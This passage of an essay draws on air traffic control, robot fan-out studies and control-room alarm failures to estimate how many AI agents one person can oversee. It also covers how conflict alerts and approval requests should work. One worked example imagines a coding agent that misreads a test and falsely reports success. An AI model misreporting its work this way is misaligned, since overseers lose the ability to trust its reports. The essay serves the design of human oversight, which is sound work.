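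Handing over decisions did not seem to free the controllers in these two experiments to understand everything else, although it seemed to do so for the students with the drifting boxes. Metzger and Parasuraman found no reduction in workload from monitoring, so their controllers may have had no attention to spare. Willems and Truitt did find a reduction, but awareness still fell. Issuing clearances may be part of how controllers build the picture. To instruct an aircraft, a controller has to find it, think about where it is going and predict what the change will do.

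For someone overseeing agents, how the loss changes with traffic may matter more than the average loss. A trial with three agents could suggest that watching works well without showing what happens with fifteen. Asking the overseers would not help much if they are as unaware of the decline as these controllers were.

### Conflict alerts

Computers can predict conflicts between aircraft because the problem is mostly geometry. Let **r** be the position of one aircraft relative to another and **v** its relative velocity. If neither changes course or speed, they will be closest after a time

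t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**),

and the distance between them will then be the length of **r** + **v**t. Suppose one aircraft is flying east at eight miles a minute. Another, at the same altitude, is 40 miles to the east and 44 miles to the south of it, flying north at the same speed. They will be closest after five and a quarter minutes, at 2.8 miles. They will break the five-mile limit slightly earlier, after 4.9 minutes.

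American controllers have had two tools based on such predictions. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how they worked at the time. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two to three minutes ahead. In the example, it would give no warning for about two minutes, then make both data blocks flash. Conflict Probe also uses the filed flight plan and any cleared changes to the route, and can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. A red number beside a flight indicates predicted losses of separation. A yellow number means that the zones of uncertainty around two aircraft are expected to come too close, even if the aircraft themselves are not.

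Conflict Probe gave much earlier warning, but its numbers appeared only on the data side, the part of the workstation for plans and flight data. The radar-side controller, who talks to the pilots, did not see them. A controller working alone in heavy traffic would rarely or never look at the data side. The FAA wanted to put the warnings on the radar side as well, but controllers thought too many of them were false.

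It was hard to decide how accurate the warnings had to be. Rein and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies of imperfect aids and estimated that an aid must be right about 65% of the time before people do better with it than without it (95% confidence interval: 39% to 72%). Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group, so the threshold is a rough guide at best.

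Conflict Probe passed or failed this test depending on how the analysts counted pairs that were never in conflict. For example, a tool might check 10,000 pairs of aircraft, 100 of them in real conflict, and catch 95 of the conflicts while giving 95 false alarms. It is right about 99% of all pairs, since it correctly ignores 9,805 harmless ones. If those 9,805 are excluded, it is right about 95 of the remaining 195, or 49%. The controller sees only the warnings, half of which are false. A supplier of monitoring software for AI agents could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a tool with the same results.

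False alarms did not seem to make controllers ignore Conflict Alert. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 real alerts and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert appeared, so they were using it mainly to confirm what they already knew. This may explain why false alerts did little damage. People who depend on alerts because they don't already know what is happening might react differently.

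A false alarm also takes time to check. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that occurred although the detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that checking the possible conflicts the tool flags may leave controllers less time to look for conflicts themselves. Some warnings are correct by the tool's rules but still useless. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes nuisance alerts that continue after the controller has resolved a conflict, because the software has not registered the solution.

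Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in two experiments. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less work. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were with no aid. A single conflict is weak evidence, but the participants were professionals doing a simulated version of their own job, which partly addresses the objection that such findings come from students and simple tasks.

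### Keeping the traffic within limits

Air traffic control sets a limit on how many aircraft each sector should hold, rather than relying on individual skill to cope with any amount of traffic. The limit depends on how long flights stay in the sector and how complicated their paths are. Software compares the limits with filed flight plans and warns traffic managers of an overload hours or minutes ahead. The managers can then hold flights on the ground, send them around the sector or space them further apart on the way in. A delay on the ground is usually safer and cheaper than one in the air.

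Supervisors can also split a busy sector in two and put a controller in charge of each part, so that neither has to follow all the aircraft. But every flight that crosses the new boundary needs a handoff, and if two conflicting aircraft are on opposite sides, the controllers have to resolve the conflict together. Splitting therefore helps less when many flights cross the boundary.

The alternative is to add a second person to the same sector. One controller watches the radar and talks to pilots, while the other manages flight data, coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks further ahead. This avoids creating a new boundary, but the two need a shared understanding of the traffic. Conflict Probe's placement was a weakness because its early warnings went to the person who could not instruct the pilots.

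Limits on traffic cannot prevent every error. Several older studies found more operational errors at low and moderate workload than at high workload, though this may be only because controllers spend fewer hours at high workload. Traffic limits must therefore be combined with some way of keeping controllers engaged when little is happening. High workload can still contribute to accidents, and investigators named it as a factor in a collision at Los Angeles airport, according to the National Academies volume.

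### What a sector would be for agents

Controllers' methods depend on features of aircraft that agents lack. Aircraft mostly follow filed plans. When FAA engineers tested Conflict Probe on Chicago traffic, they excluded encounters in which a flight was well off its route, because false alerts about such flights would have distorted the results. An agent may leave its plan whenever a test fails, and it may start other agents that nobody planned for. Aircraft also share a few variables that anyone can compare by subtraction, whereas agents' tasks, such as renaming a function and adding refunds, have no such common measure.

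The idea of a sector carries over better, but it would change how most people divide a fleet. Controllers divide the airspace. Ana and Ben divided the agents, with Ana taking 1 to 3 and Ben 4 to 6, which is like giving each controller a list of flights to follow wherever they go. If Ana owned the payments code and Ben the website, every agent's changes to the payments file would go to Ana, so she would see both edits.

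Others favor dividing the work by flight. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) considers how to divide the flights in shared airspace between a controller and a computer. This creates mixed conflicts, between a flight controlled by the person and one controlled by the computer, and someone has to decide in advance who resolves them. Ana and Ben have the same problem whenever their agents meet.

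Dividing by territory also has a drawback, because an aircraft is in only one place at a time, while an agent may change the payments code, the website and a database within a minute. When an aircraft will briefly enter a neighbouring sector, its controller can use a procedure called a point-out, which means asking the neighbouring controller for approval but keeping responsibility for the flight. Something similar could work for agents that make a small change in another overseer's area. If most tasks need several point-outs, the boundaries are probably in the wrong place.

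A conflict alert for agents would have to compare what they read and change. Let R be the set of things an agent will read and W the set it will change. Agents 2 and 5 may conflict if any of these overlaps contains something:

W₂ ∩ W₅,  W₂ ∩ R₅,  R₂ ∩ W₅.

Programmers have long used this test to decide which operations can safely run at the same time. It would catch the two edits to the payments file as soon as both plans existed. It would also raise a false alarm if both agents were only correcting comments, and it would miss a conflict of meaning that involves nothing on the lists. For example, if agent 3 starts recording prices in cents and agent 6 writes a separate report from an old copy of the pricing rules, the report will be wrong by a factor of a hundred even though neither agent touched the other's work.

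The distinction between Conflict Probe and Conflict Alert also applies to agents. A probe would compare agents' plans and give early but unreliable warnings, while an alert would compare their current actions and give less notice. Because agents change their plans so often, it would also make sense to warn the overseer when an agent starts reading or changing things that its plan did not mention. Developers could test these tools by shifting recorded agent traces in time so that two agents' work overlaps, much as the FAA engineers shifted recorded flights to create conflicts that controllers had prevented in reality.

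A handoff between overseers could follow the controllers' order almost exactly. Ana offers the agent, Ben looks at its trace and accepts, and Ana resolves any conflict with her other agents. The agent's escalations start going to Ben only after that. A relief briefing would need more care. The replay study suggests that it should begin with instructions that agents have received but not finished, since watching controllers knew least about those. Overseers could also ask each agent to restate its instructions, as a pilot does in a readback. This takes little effort and can catch a misunderstanding, but it cannot show that the agent will comply.

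Capacity limits are the hardest part of air traffic control to apply to agents. The decline at eight to ten aircraft was found in people watching replays of traffic they had never controlled, so it doesn't establish a safe number of agents. The number of agents is also a weaker guide to workload than the number of aircraft, because one agent may need nothing for an hour while another needs three difficult decisions in ten minutes. But the flow of work is easier to control with agents. A team can leave a task in the queue with almost no downside, just as an airport holds a flight at the gate, and it can usually pause an agent that has already started, which a controller can't do with an aircraft in the air.

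## Drones and robots: how many one person can supervise

An airspace sector's limit depends on the traffic in that sector. Robotics researchers have tried to find a more general method, which uses a robot's behaviour to calculate how many such robots one person can keep usefully at work. They call that number fan-out. Calculating it takes only two measurements and one line of arithmetic, which makes it attractive for AI agents too. Whether it gives a sensible answer for them depends mostly on what they do when something goes wrong.

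### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the idea with an imaginary robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks. Its user gives it a compass direction and can then do something else while the robot drives that way. When the robot meets an obstacle, it stops and waits. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user needs to get it working acceptably again.

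Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the user's time. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works usefully for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of its overseer's time. During those 10 minutes, the overseer can spend two minutes on each of five other agents, returning to the first just as it needs help. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is therefore 10/2 + 1 = 6.

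A high fan-out does not always mean that more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If the coding agent took 20 minutes over the same work, its fan-out would rise to 11. More capable robots may also need longer instructions. An agent that can work alone for an hour, but needs a specification that takes 20 minutes to write, has a fan-out of four.

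Neglect time also depends partly on the user. People step in early when they distrust a robot or can see that it is heading for a dead end. Interaction time is even harder to measure, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly and calculating interaction time as NT/(FO − 1). To measure fan-out, an experimenter can add robots until the team's results stop improving, which takes many trials, or give someone too many robots and count how many are working at a typical moment. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed a version of this approach based on how long each robot stays active.

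In these measurements, a limit of the task can look like a limit of the person. Two targets need at most two robots, however skilled the user is, and robots that all start in one corner will block each other. Likewise, a seventh coding agent may add nothing because the program has only six pieces of work that can be done in parallel.

### Waiting for a person

The formula describes an overseer who notices every need immediately and never has two agents asking at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

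FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

WT is the time a vehicle waits in a queue while the operator deals with another one, plus the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. IT already includes the time the operator spends working out what to do after turning to the vehicle.

If each interaction with the coding agents also involves one minute of queueing and two minutes before the overseer notices that an agent needs attention, fan-out falls from 6 to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

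Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones that were attacking targets. The drones flew themselves, but unexpected events forced operators to change plans seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in the other. Delays because operators didn't notice that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 for queueing. Some participants forgot to fire on a target and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a danger zone. Including the delays reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the planning display gave.

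The drop was 36% with the most automated display, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. People did much worse with a display that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were currently doing, much like Kaber and Endsley's students who had lined up targets in advance. An overseer who spends a long time rearranging agents' task lists could easily make the same mistake.

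Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell inferred lost awareness from inactivity, counting the time when a drone needed something and the operator was doing nothing else. Someone studying the screen without clicking would have looked the same as someone who had noticed nothing. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment could not test whether performance broke down at the predicted number. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

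Another problem is that the formula puts both delays in the denominator, as if they used up the operator's time. That is fair for unnoticed needs as Cummings and Mitchell measured them, because the operator was idle. But while one drone is queueing, the operator is doing useful work with another, so the formula seems to give queues too much weight, at least where waiting does no damage.

### How busy is too busy

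Queues form well before an overseer runs out of time, because agents do not take turns asking for help. Suppose the coding agents' spells of work and the overseer's interactions vary randomly around the same averages of 10 and two minutes, and the overseer notices every request at once. If both times follow the exponential distribution, the usual assumption in simple queueing models, the results are as follows:

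| Agents | Share of time the overseer is busy | Average wait in the queue | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.7 |

Six agents would keep the overseer busy all the time if their timing were perfect, and five of them would always be working. About four are working when the timing is random. Going from six agents to eight adds only about two-thirds of an agent's work and nearly doubles the time an agent waits for the overseer.

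Utilisation is the share of time that an operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilisation passed 70%. In one, a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight to newly discovered targets while doing secondary tasks. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness fell. The missiles were highly automated and needed only new destinations, which helps explain why people could manage 12 of them, while some of Cummings and Mitchell's participants could not manage four drones when plans changed frequently.

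The decline at 16 missiles resembles the one Metzger and Parasuraman found among controllers with 17 aircraft. The limit depends on how often each vehicle needs attention, so neither 16 nor 17 should be treated as general. Utilisation takes that into account, so the 70% threshold is more likely to apply to other work. In the table, the overseer passes 70% at five agents.

How much the waits matter depends on what a waiting agent is doing. A waiting drone may be circling within range of enemy missiles, whereas a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question loses only time. An overseer of coding agents might therefore reasonably accept long queues and run eight agents to get more work done. But an overseer who spends 93% of the time answering questions has little time left to look at the agents that haven't asked any.

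### The cost of switching

An agent's interaction time can also vary. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into an instruction. The first two get harder as the number of robots grows, and they expect the second, which they call context acquisition, to be the main limit on fan-out no matter how capable the robots become.

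A simple calculation shows why. Suppose every additional agent adds 15 seconds to each interaction, because the overseer has more to search through and more to keep separate. With N agents, an interaction takes 2 + 0.25(N − 1) minutes, and fan-out is the N that satisfies

N = 10 / (2 + 0.25(N − 1)) + 1,

which is about 4.5 instead of 6. If better agents then double the neglect time to 20 minutes, fan-out rises only to 6.8. With a fixed interaction time it would have risen to 11.

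Software can help the overseer choose which agent to attend to, but each method has a drawback. Rotating through the agents in order requires no decision from the overseer, but leaves urgent cases waiting. Showing everything lets the overseer choose well but takes longer. Ranking agents by apparent need is quick, but it only works if the ranking is good. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has detected the most movement. In a storm, the guard will see only trees moving in the wind. Similarly, if a fleet's ranking is based on lack of progress, an agent with a broken test environment could stay at the top of the list all day, even though the best decision might be to abandon its task.

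Automatic selection may also slow the next step, because an overseer whom the software sends to an agent has to find out why it needs attention, which an overseer who chose the agent would already know. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, therefore estimated the time needed to understand a self-driving vehicle's situation separately from the time needed to intervene. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate the two in their experiment because their software recorded when a participant selected a drone, but not when the participant understood what was wrong with it.

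Olsen and Goodrich recommend moving as much as possible from the user's memory to the screen. Someone who drives a robot through its front camera has to remember what is beside and behind it, unless the display shows it. Similarly, a coding agent might provide a short record of what it has decided since the overseer last checked and which alternatives it rejected. If the record is accurate, it should help the overseer get back into the work faster.

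Switching between robots probably takes more effort when the fleet is mixed. Olsen and Goodrich note that a user moving to a different kind of robot has to recall what that robot can do as well as what it is doing. An overseer who could easily supervise five similar agents may be near the limit with three working on the same program, a fourth answering customers' emails and a fifth managing servers.

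### A commander with a hundred robots

Most measured limits are small, although they vary with what the person has to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that one experienced operator could supervise the health and status of up to 15 unmanned aircraft, but could manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. For *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, researchers at Coventry University had 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated automated vehicles. They separated monitoring from intervening because earlier experiments had mixed the two and produced estimates anywhere from two to 12. They settled on five vehicles, according to IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*

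*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers yes, although the figures above make that seem impossible. The paper reports on the final field exercise of OFFSET, a US military programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. Adams and colleagues belonged to one of the programme's two main teams. Their team's commander stood in a closed room wearing a virtual reality headset and directed small drones and wheeled robots around the town. The robots searched for printed tags that represented clues, hostile fighters and a high-value target.

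The commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building. Software then chose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes and tried to get around obstructions. Drones that had finished flew back to the launch area by themselves. In an account published by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it slightly.

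On 16 November, the commander started with a plan intended to send out all 91 physical robots. It contained eight orders, or about 11 robots per order. In fan-out terms, this was closer to supervising eight things than 91, which is well within the range of the smaller studies. If one instruction serves a group of g robots, and the group needs no more attention than a single robot would, the number of robots is

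g × (NT/IT + 1).

Six groups of 15 make 90 robots, though the commander's fan-out is still six.

The commanders sometimes could not give orders to groups and had to select robots one at a time, for example when people were standing near the real drones and the software could not be trusted to send out only simulated ones. Both said this added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. One commander described feeling "red lined" in such periods.

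Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were above the overload threshold. They give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Overload was most common in the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when 16% of the estimates were above the threshold. During that period, visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible.

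The longest overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network had been failing, the team was restarting its systems with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was struggling to issue orders. A failing tool seems to affect an overseer's workload at least as much as the size of the fleet does.

The workload estimates have serious gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. A fixed average cannot show when the commander had too much to look at, which is a major omission because the job is largely visual. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and stress appears to have inflated the physical part of the score. The two commanders had helped build the system and had four years' experience with the project, so their results are weak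 evidence of how an ordinary operator would do.

The figure of 100 robots often included simulated vehicles, and the commander had help from other people. Most drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before someone had to change their batteries. On 16 November, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, though not all at once, after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had orders at the same time, but all of them were simulated. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the communications. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles, with a commander who set objectives and did not directly command the swarm. A company that assigned one person to 100 robots without supporting staff would be trying something this team never did.

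The most important gap for situation awareness is that nobody tested what the commanders knew. In one episode, they cannot have known much about where the robots were, because the network fell behind and the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date. The commanders knew the display was wrong but kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," said one, who also found the episode overloading. An overseer who did not notice that a dashboard had frozen might instead feel comfortable.

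On the last day both commanders worked together, one taking the west of the town and the other the east, much as two controllers split a sector. One said this lowered their workload, and that commander's workload estimates showed no overload. The other felt busier, partly because they had to work out whether something near the boundary resulted from their own orders or their colleague's. Adams and colleagues had no sensor data for this second commander, so it is not clear how much the split helped overall.

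Orders to groups could suit some fleets of AI agents. If 50 programs need the same small update, one instruction can start 50 agents, and an agent that fails can hand its task to another. Reviewing the results as a group is harder. In the exercise, software matched each tag to a list and showed the commander only the most relevant finds. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that sometimes misidentified what it saw might increase workload. An overseer who has to read all 50 changes to check whether they are correct still has to supervise the agents one at a time.

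### Where the model fails for AI agents

Fan-out is calculated as if each robot's task were independent of the others. Cummings and Mitchell state this assumption, and it held for their simulated drones. It did not hold for agents 2 and 5, because both planned to edit the payments file. Each might have had a neglect time of 10 minutes when working alone, but with both running, someone had to compare their plans. If the overseer has to check each agent's work against every other agent's, interactions get longer as the fleet grows, and fan-out falls as it does when switching between robots takes extra time.

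The model also assumes that the overseer can see when an agent needs help. The extended formula allows for a delay in noticing, but someone has to measure that delay. Cummings and Mitchell could because they designed the simulation and knew when each problem began. When an agent is doing real work, people may find out when a problem began only after reading the trace, if they find out at all.

Alerts can shorten the delay for problems that software can recognise. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had novices monitor three or six simulated robots, with or without explicit warnings. Every five seconds another robot strayed from its planned route, and it might stop completely if it did not find its way back. When participants had warnings, they tended to fixate on them. That is useful when the warnings cover everything that matters, but it could draw attention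 away from an agent whose problem triggers no warning. Even without a warning, participants could see on the map that a robot had left its route, whereas a coding agent that has misunderstood its task may show no deviation from its plan.

Finally, the imaginary robot in the field stops when it is stuck, which limits the damage to lost time and makes the need for help easy to see. But Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that is getting rapidly closer to its target while driving into a dead end. It appears to be making excellent progress, but its real progress is negative because it will have to back out.

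An agent that continues confidently in the wrong direction does the same, and it distorts the fan-out calculation as well as the work. Suppose, as before, that the coding agents work usefully for 10 minutes at a time. Four times out of five, an agent then stops and asks for help, which takes two minutes. The fifth time, it misreads a test result and spends another 20 minutes rewriting the wrong part of the program before reporting success. An overseer who accepts that report counts four periods of 10 minutes and one of 30, an average of 14, each followed by two minutes of interaction. Fan-out then appears to be 14/2 + 1 = 8.

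If the overseer notices the mistake when the agent reports and needs 12 minutes to locate it, undo the damage and give new instructions, the average interaction takes (4 × 2 + 12)/5 = 4 minutes. The useful time is still 10 minutes, so fan-out is really 10/4 + 1 = 3.5. The errors make the agents look more independent than the original estimate of six implied, but they reduce the number that one person can properly supervise. An overseer who relied on the inflated estimate would add agents, and so have less time to discover the true limit.

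## Control rooms: too many alarms, and alarms that stopped

An overseer who cannot watch every agent needs signals that show when one needs attention. Industrial control rooms have worked this way for decades. A refinery or a power grid produces thousands of measurements, so a computer compares them with set limits and raises an alarm when one goes too high or too low. Two accidents show how this can fail. At a Welsh refinery in 1994, operators had far more alarms than they could read. In Ohio in 2003, the alarms stopped working, and the operators took the quiet to mean nothing was wrong.

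### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and started a fire in one of them. Operators shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the cracker's vessels stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and the excess went into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and filled a drum meant to keep liquid out of the flare. A pipe leading from the drum broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the resulting cloud exploded at 13:23.

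In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators faced about 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the excessive number of alarms among several failings. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the consequences and had not maintained its instruments properly. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the control panel graphics gave them no overview of the process.

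The missing overview may have mattered as much as the alarms. The operators needed to know that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, a level 2 fact that no single measurement shows. A screen comparing the two flows could have revealed the problem well before the last 11 minutes, whatever the valve indicator showed. With ten alarms instead of 275, the operators would have had time to think, but they would still have had to compare the flows themselves.

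### The Ohio blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio blacked out an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer records and recorded phone calls. The table covers the local utility, FirstEnergy, and four of its main transmission lines. A line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it. AEP is a neighbouring utility.

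| Time | On the grid and in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm. AEP phones at 14:32, but operators see nothing at their end |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Computer staff receive automatic pages but do not tell the operators |
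| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | Nobody asks the operators whether alarms are working |
| 15:19 | AEP confirms the 14:27 trip | An operator replies that, with no alarms, they see no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips | No alarm. Power plants soon phone about disturbances |
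| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips for good | At 15:42 an operator tells computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips | The failure spreads beyond Ohio |

FirstEnergy's later analysis suggested that the software had stalled while processing one alarm, and that new data had piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. After the restart, diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, and the computer staff believed they had fixed the problem.

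Some displays also appeared current when they were showing old data. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a straight line, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed. At times, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds.

Most of the system was still collecting accurate data and passing it to neighbouring organisations. The operators could have searched their displays for changes by hand, but they did not know they needed to. They judged the phone calls by what their screens showed. One operator thought the trouble must be "somebody else's problem", adding, "I'm not showing anything."

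The operators also shared few of the clues with each other. One worked across the hall, each kept a separate handwritten log, and they had no systematic briefing at shift changes. Someone who saw a list of six odd phone calls might have checked the alarms, but a single call is easy to dismiss.

The task force names inadequate situational awareness as a cause of the blackout. John Flach's objection that such explanations are circular is weaker here than usual, because the phone transcripts show what the operators believed before anyone knew the outcome. The first evidence that any of them recognised the computer problem comes 88 minutes after the alarms stopped and 24 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped.

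Working alarms might not have been enough, because they would have shown operators each lost line (level 1) but not that losing another could overload the rest (level 3). FirstEnergy did not routinely run the analysis that predicts such overloads. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. But FirstEnergy had no system to do this automatically, and could disconnect few customers remotely.

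The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second line of warning. Around midday, an analyst there turned off the automatic trigger for a program that estimated the state of the grid, to fix a fault, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. The analyst or a colleague found the mistake about 14:40, but missing data about another line then kept the program from working. It was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the wider collapse began. MISO did receive a signal when the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, but the signal showed only a change in a circuit breaker, and operators did not connect that change with the loss of a line.

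NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published its own report that July. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That seems right, since software will sometimes stall, and FirstEnergy had no way to tell its operators when that happened.

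### Bringing the number down

The best-known guide to alarm systems is EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide says operators should receive on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The same page quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 that the guide's limit for steady operation would allow.

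ISA-18.2 is the corresponding American standard. Drawing on both documents, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. In its example, a flood starts when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. The lower end threshold stops the system from declaring a new flood each time the rate wavers around ten.

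Long-term averages can hide a flood. A plant with exactly one alarm every ten minutes has 4,320 in a 30-day month. Adding the 275 alarms from Milford Haven's 11-minute flood raises the average only to 1.06 every ten minutes. A table of typical targets from the equipment supplier Emerson also limits floods to less than 1% of the time, but 11 minutes is about 0.03% of a month, so this flood alone would not exceed the limit. Of these measures, only those based on the worst ten minutes would clearly reveal the problem.

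The simplest way to reduce the number of alarms is to remove those that call for no action. Under IChemE's definition, an alarm must indicate a problem that the operator has to act on, but many alarms don't. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites Kragt and Bonten's 1983 finding that only 7% of alarms led to any action. Engineers can log the information from the removed alarms for anyone who wants it.

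Ranking helps operators choose among the remaining alarms. According to the equipment maker ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends making about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. But ranking cannot make up for a system that produces far too many alarms. If only 5% of the Milford Haven alarms had been high priority, operators would still have received about 14 of them in 11 minutes.

Engineers can also suppress alarms according to the state of the plant. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post, gives examples such as silencing alarms from equipment that is out of service, or hiding a "high" alarm once the "very high" one has sounded. A low-flow alarm is useful when a pump should be running, but not when an operator has just switched the pump off.

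But suppression depends on the computer having accurate data on the plant's state. At Milford Haven it showed a shut valve as open, so a rule based on that valve's position could have hidden an alarm the operators needed. *Principles for alarm systems design* recommends a set of "key alarms", including every important safety alarm, that stay visible and usable during an overload. It also covers combining basic alarms into one that describes a whole system more precisely. A combined alarm seems closer to what the Milford Haven operators lacked.

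Setting these rules is management's job. According to ABB, EEMUA 191 is clear that operators cannot be held accountable for missing an important alarm if management has let the alarm rate become unreasonable.

### Checking that the alarms still work

None of those remedies would have helped FirstEnergy's operators, who had no alarms. A quiet control room is reassuring only if the alarm system works. Suppose a serious problem develops on one afternoon in ten, and a working system catches 95% of such problems and never gives a false alarm. After an afternoon without alarms, the chance that a problem exists is about 0.6% if the system is working, but still 10% if it has failed. Operators who don't know it has failed therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 18.

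NERC's reliability standard *TOP-010-1* now requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. Notifying control-room staff matters because FirstEnergy's automatic pages went to computer staff who did not pass them on. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples, and advises designing the monitor to keep working when the alarm processor stalls.

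A heartbeat is a signal that a working program sends at regular intervals, so that its absence reveals a failure. A good heartbeat would test the whole path through the alarm processor to the operators' display system. A separate computer could send a harmless test alarm along that path once a minute and sound a warning if two in a row failed to arrive. In Ohio, this would have detected the stall within about two minutes, at around 14:16, before the first of the three lines touched a tree. A simpler heartbeat that only confirmed the program was running could have missed the failure, as the diagnostics did at 15:08.

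### Approval requests and notifications

Overseers of AI agents mainly get notifications and approval requests. A notification reports an event, such as a finished task or a failed test. An approval request seeks permission for an action, such as running a command or deleting a file. Like alarms, approval requests require a response, but most concern routine work.

For this reason, the control-room limits do not transfer directly. Six of the coding agents in the fan-out example, if perfectly timed, would produce five requests every ten minutes. That is five times the steady rate recommended for a plant, but at two minutes per review the overseer could just keep up. The overseer could not properly review ten requests in the same time.

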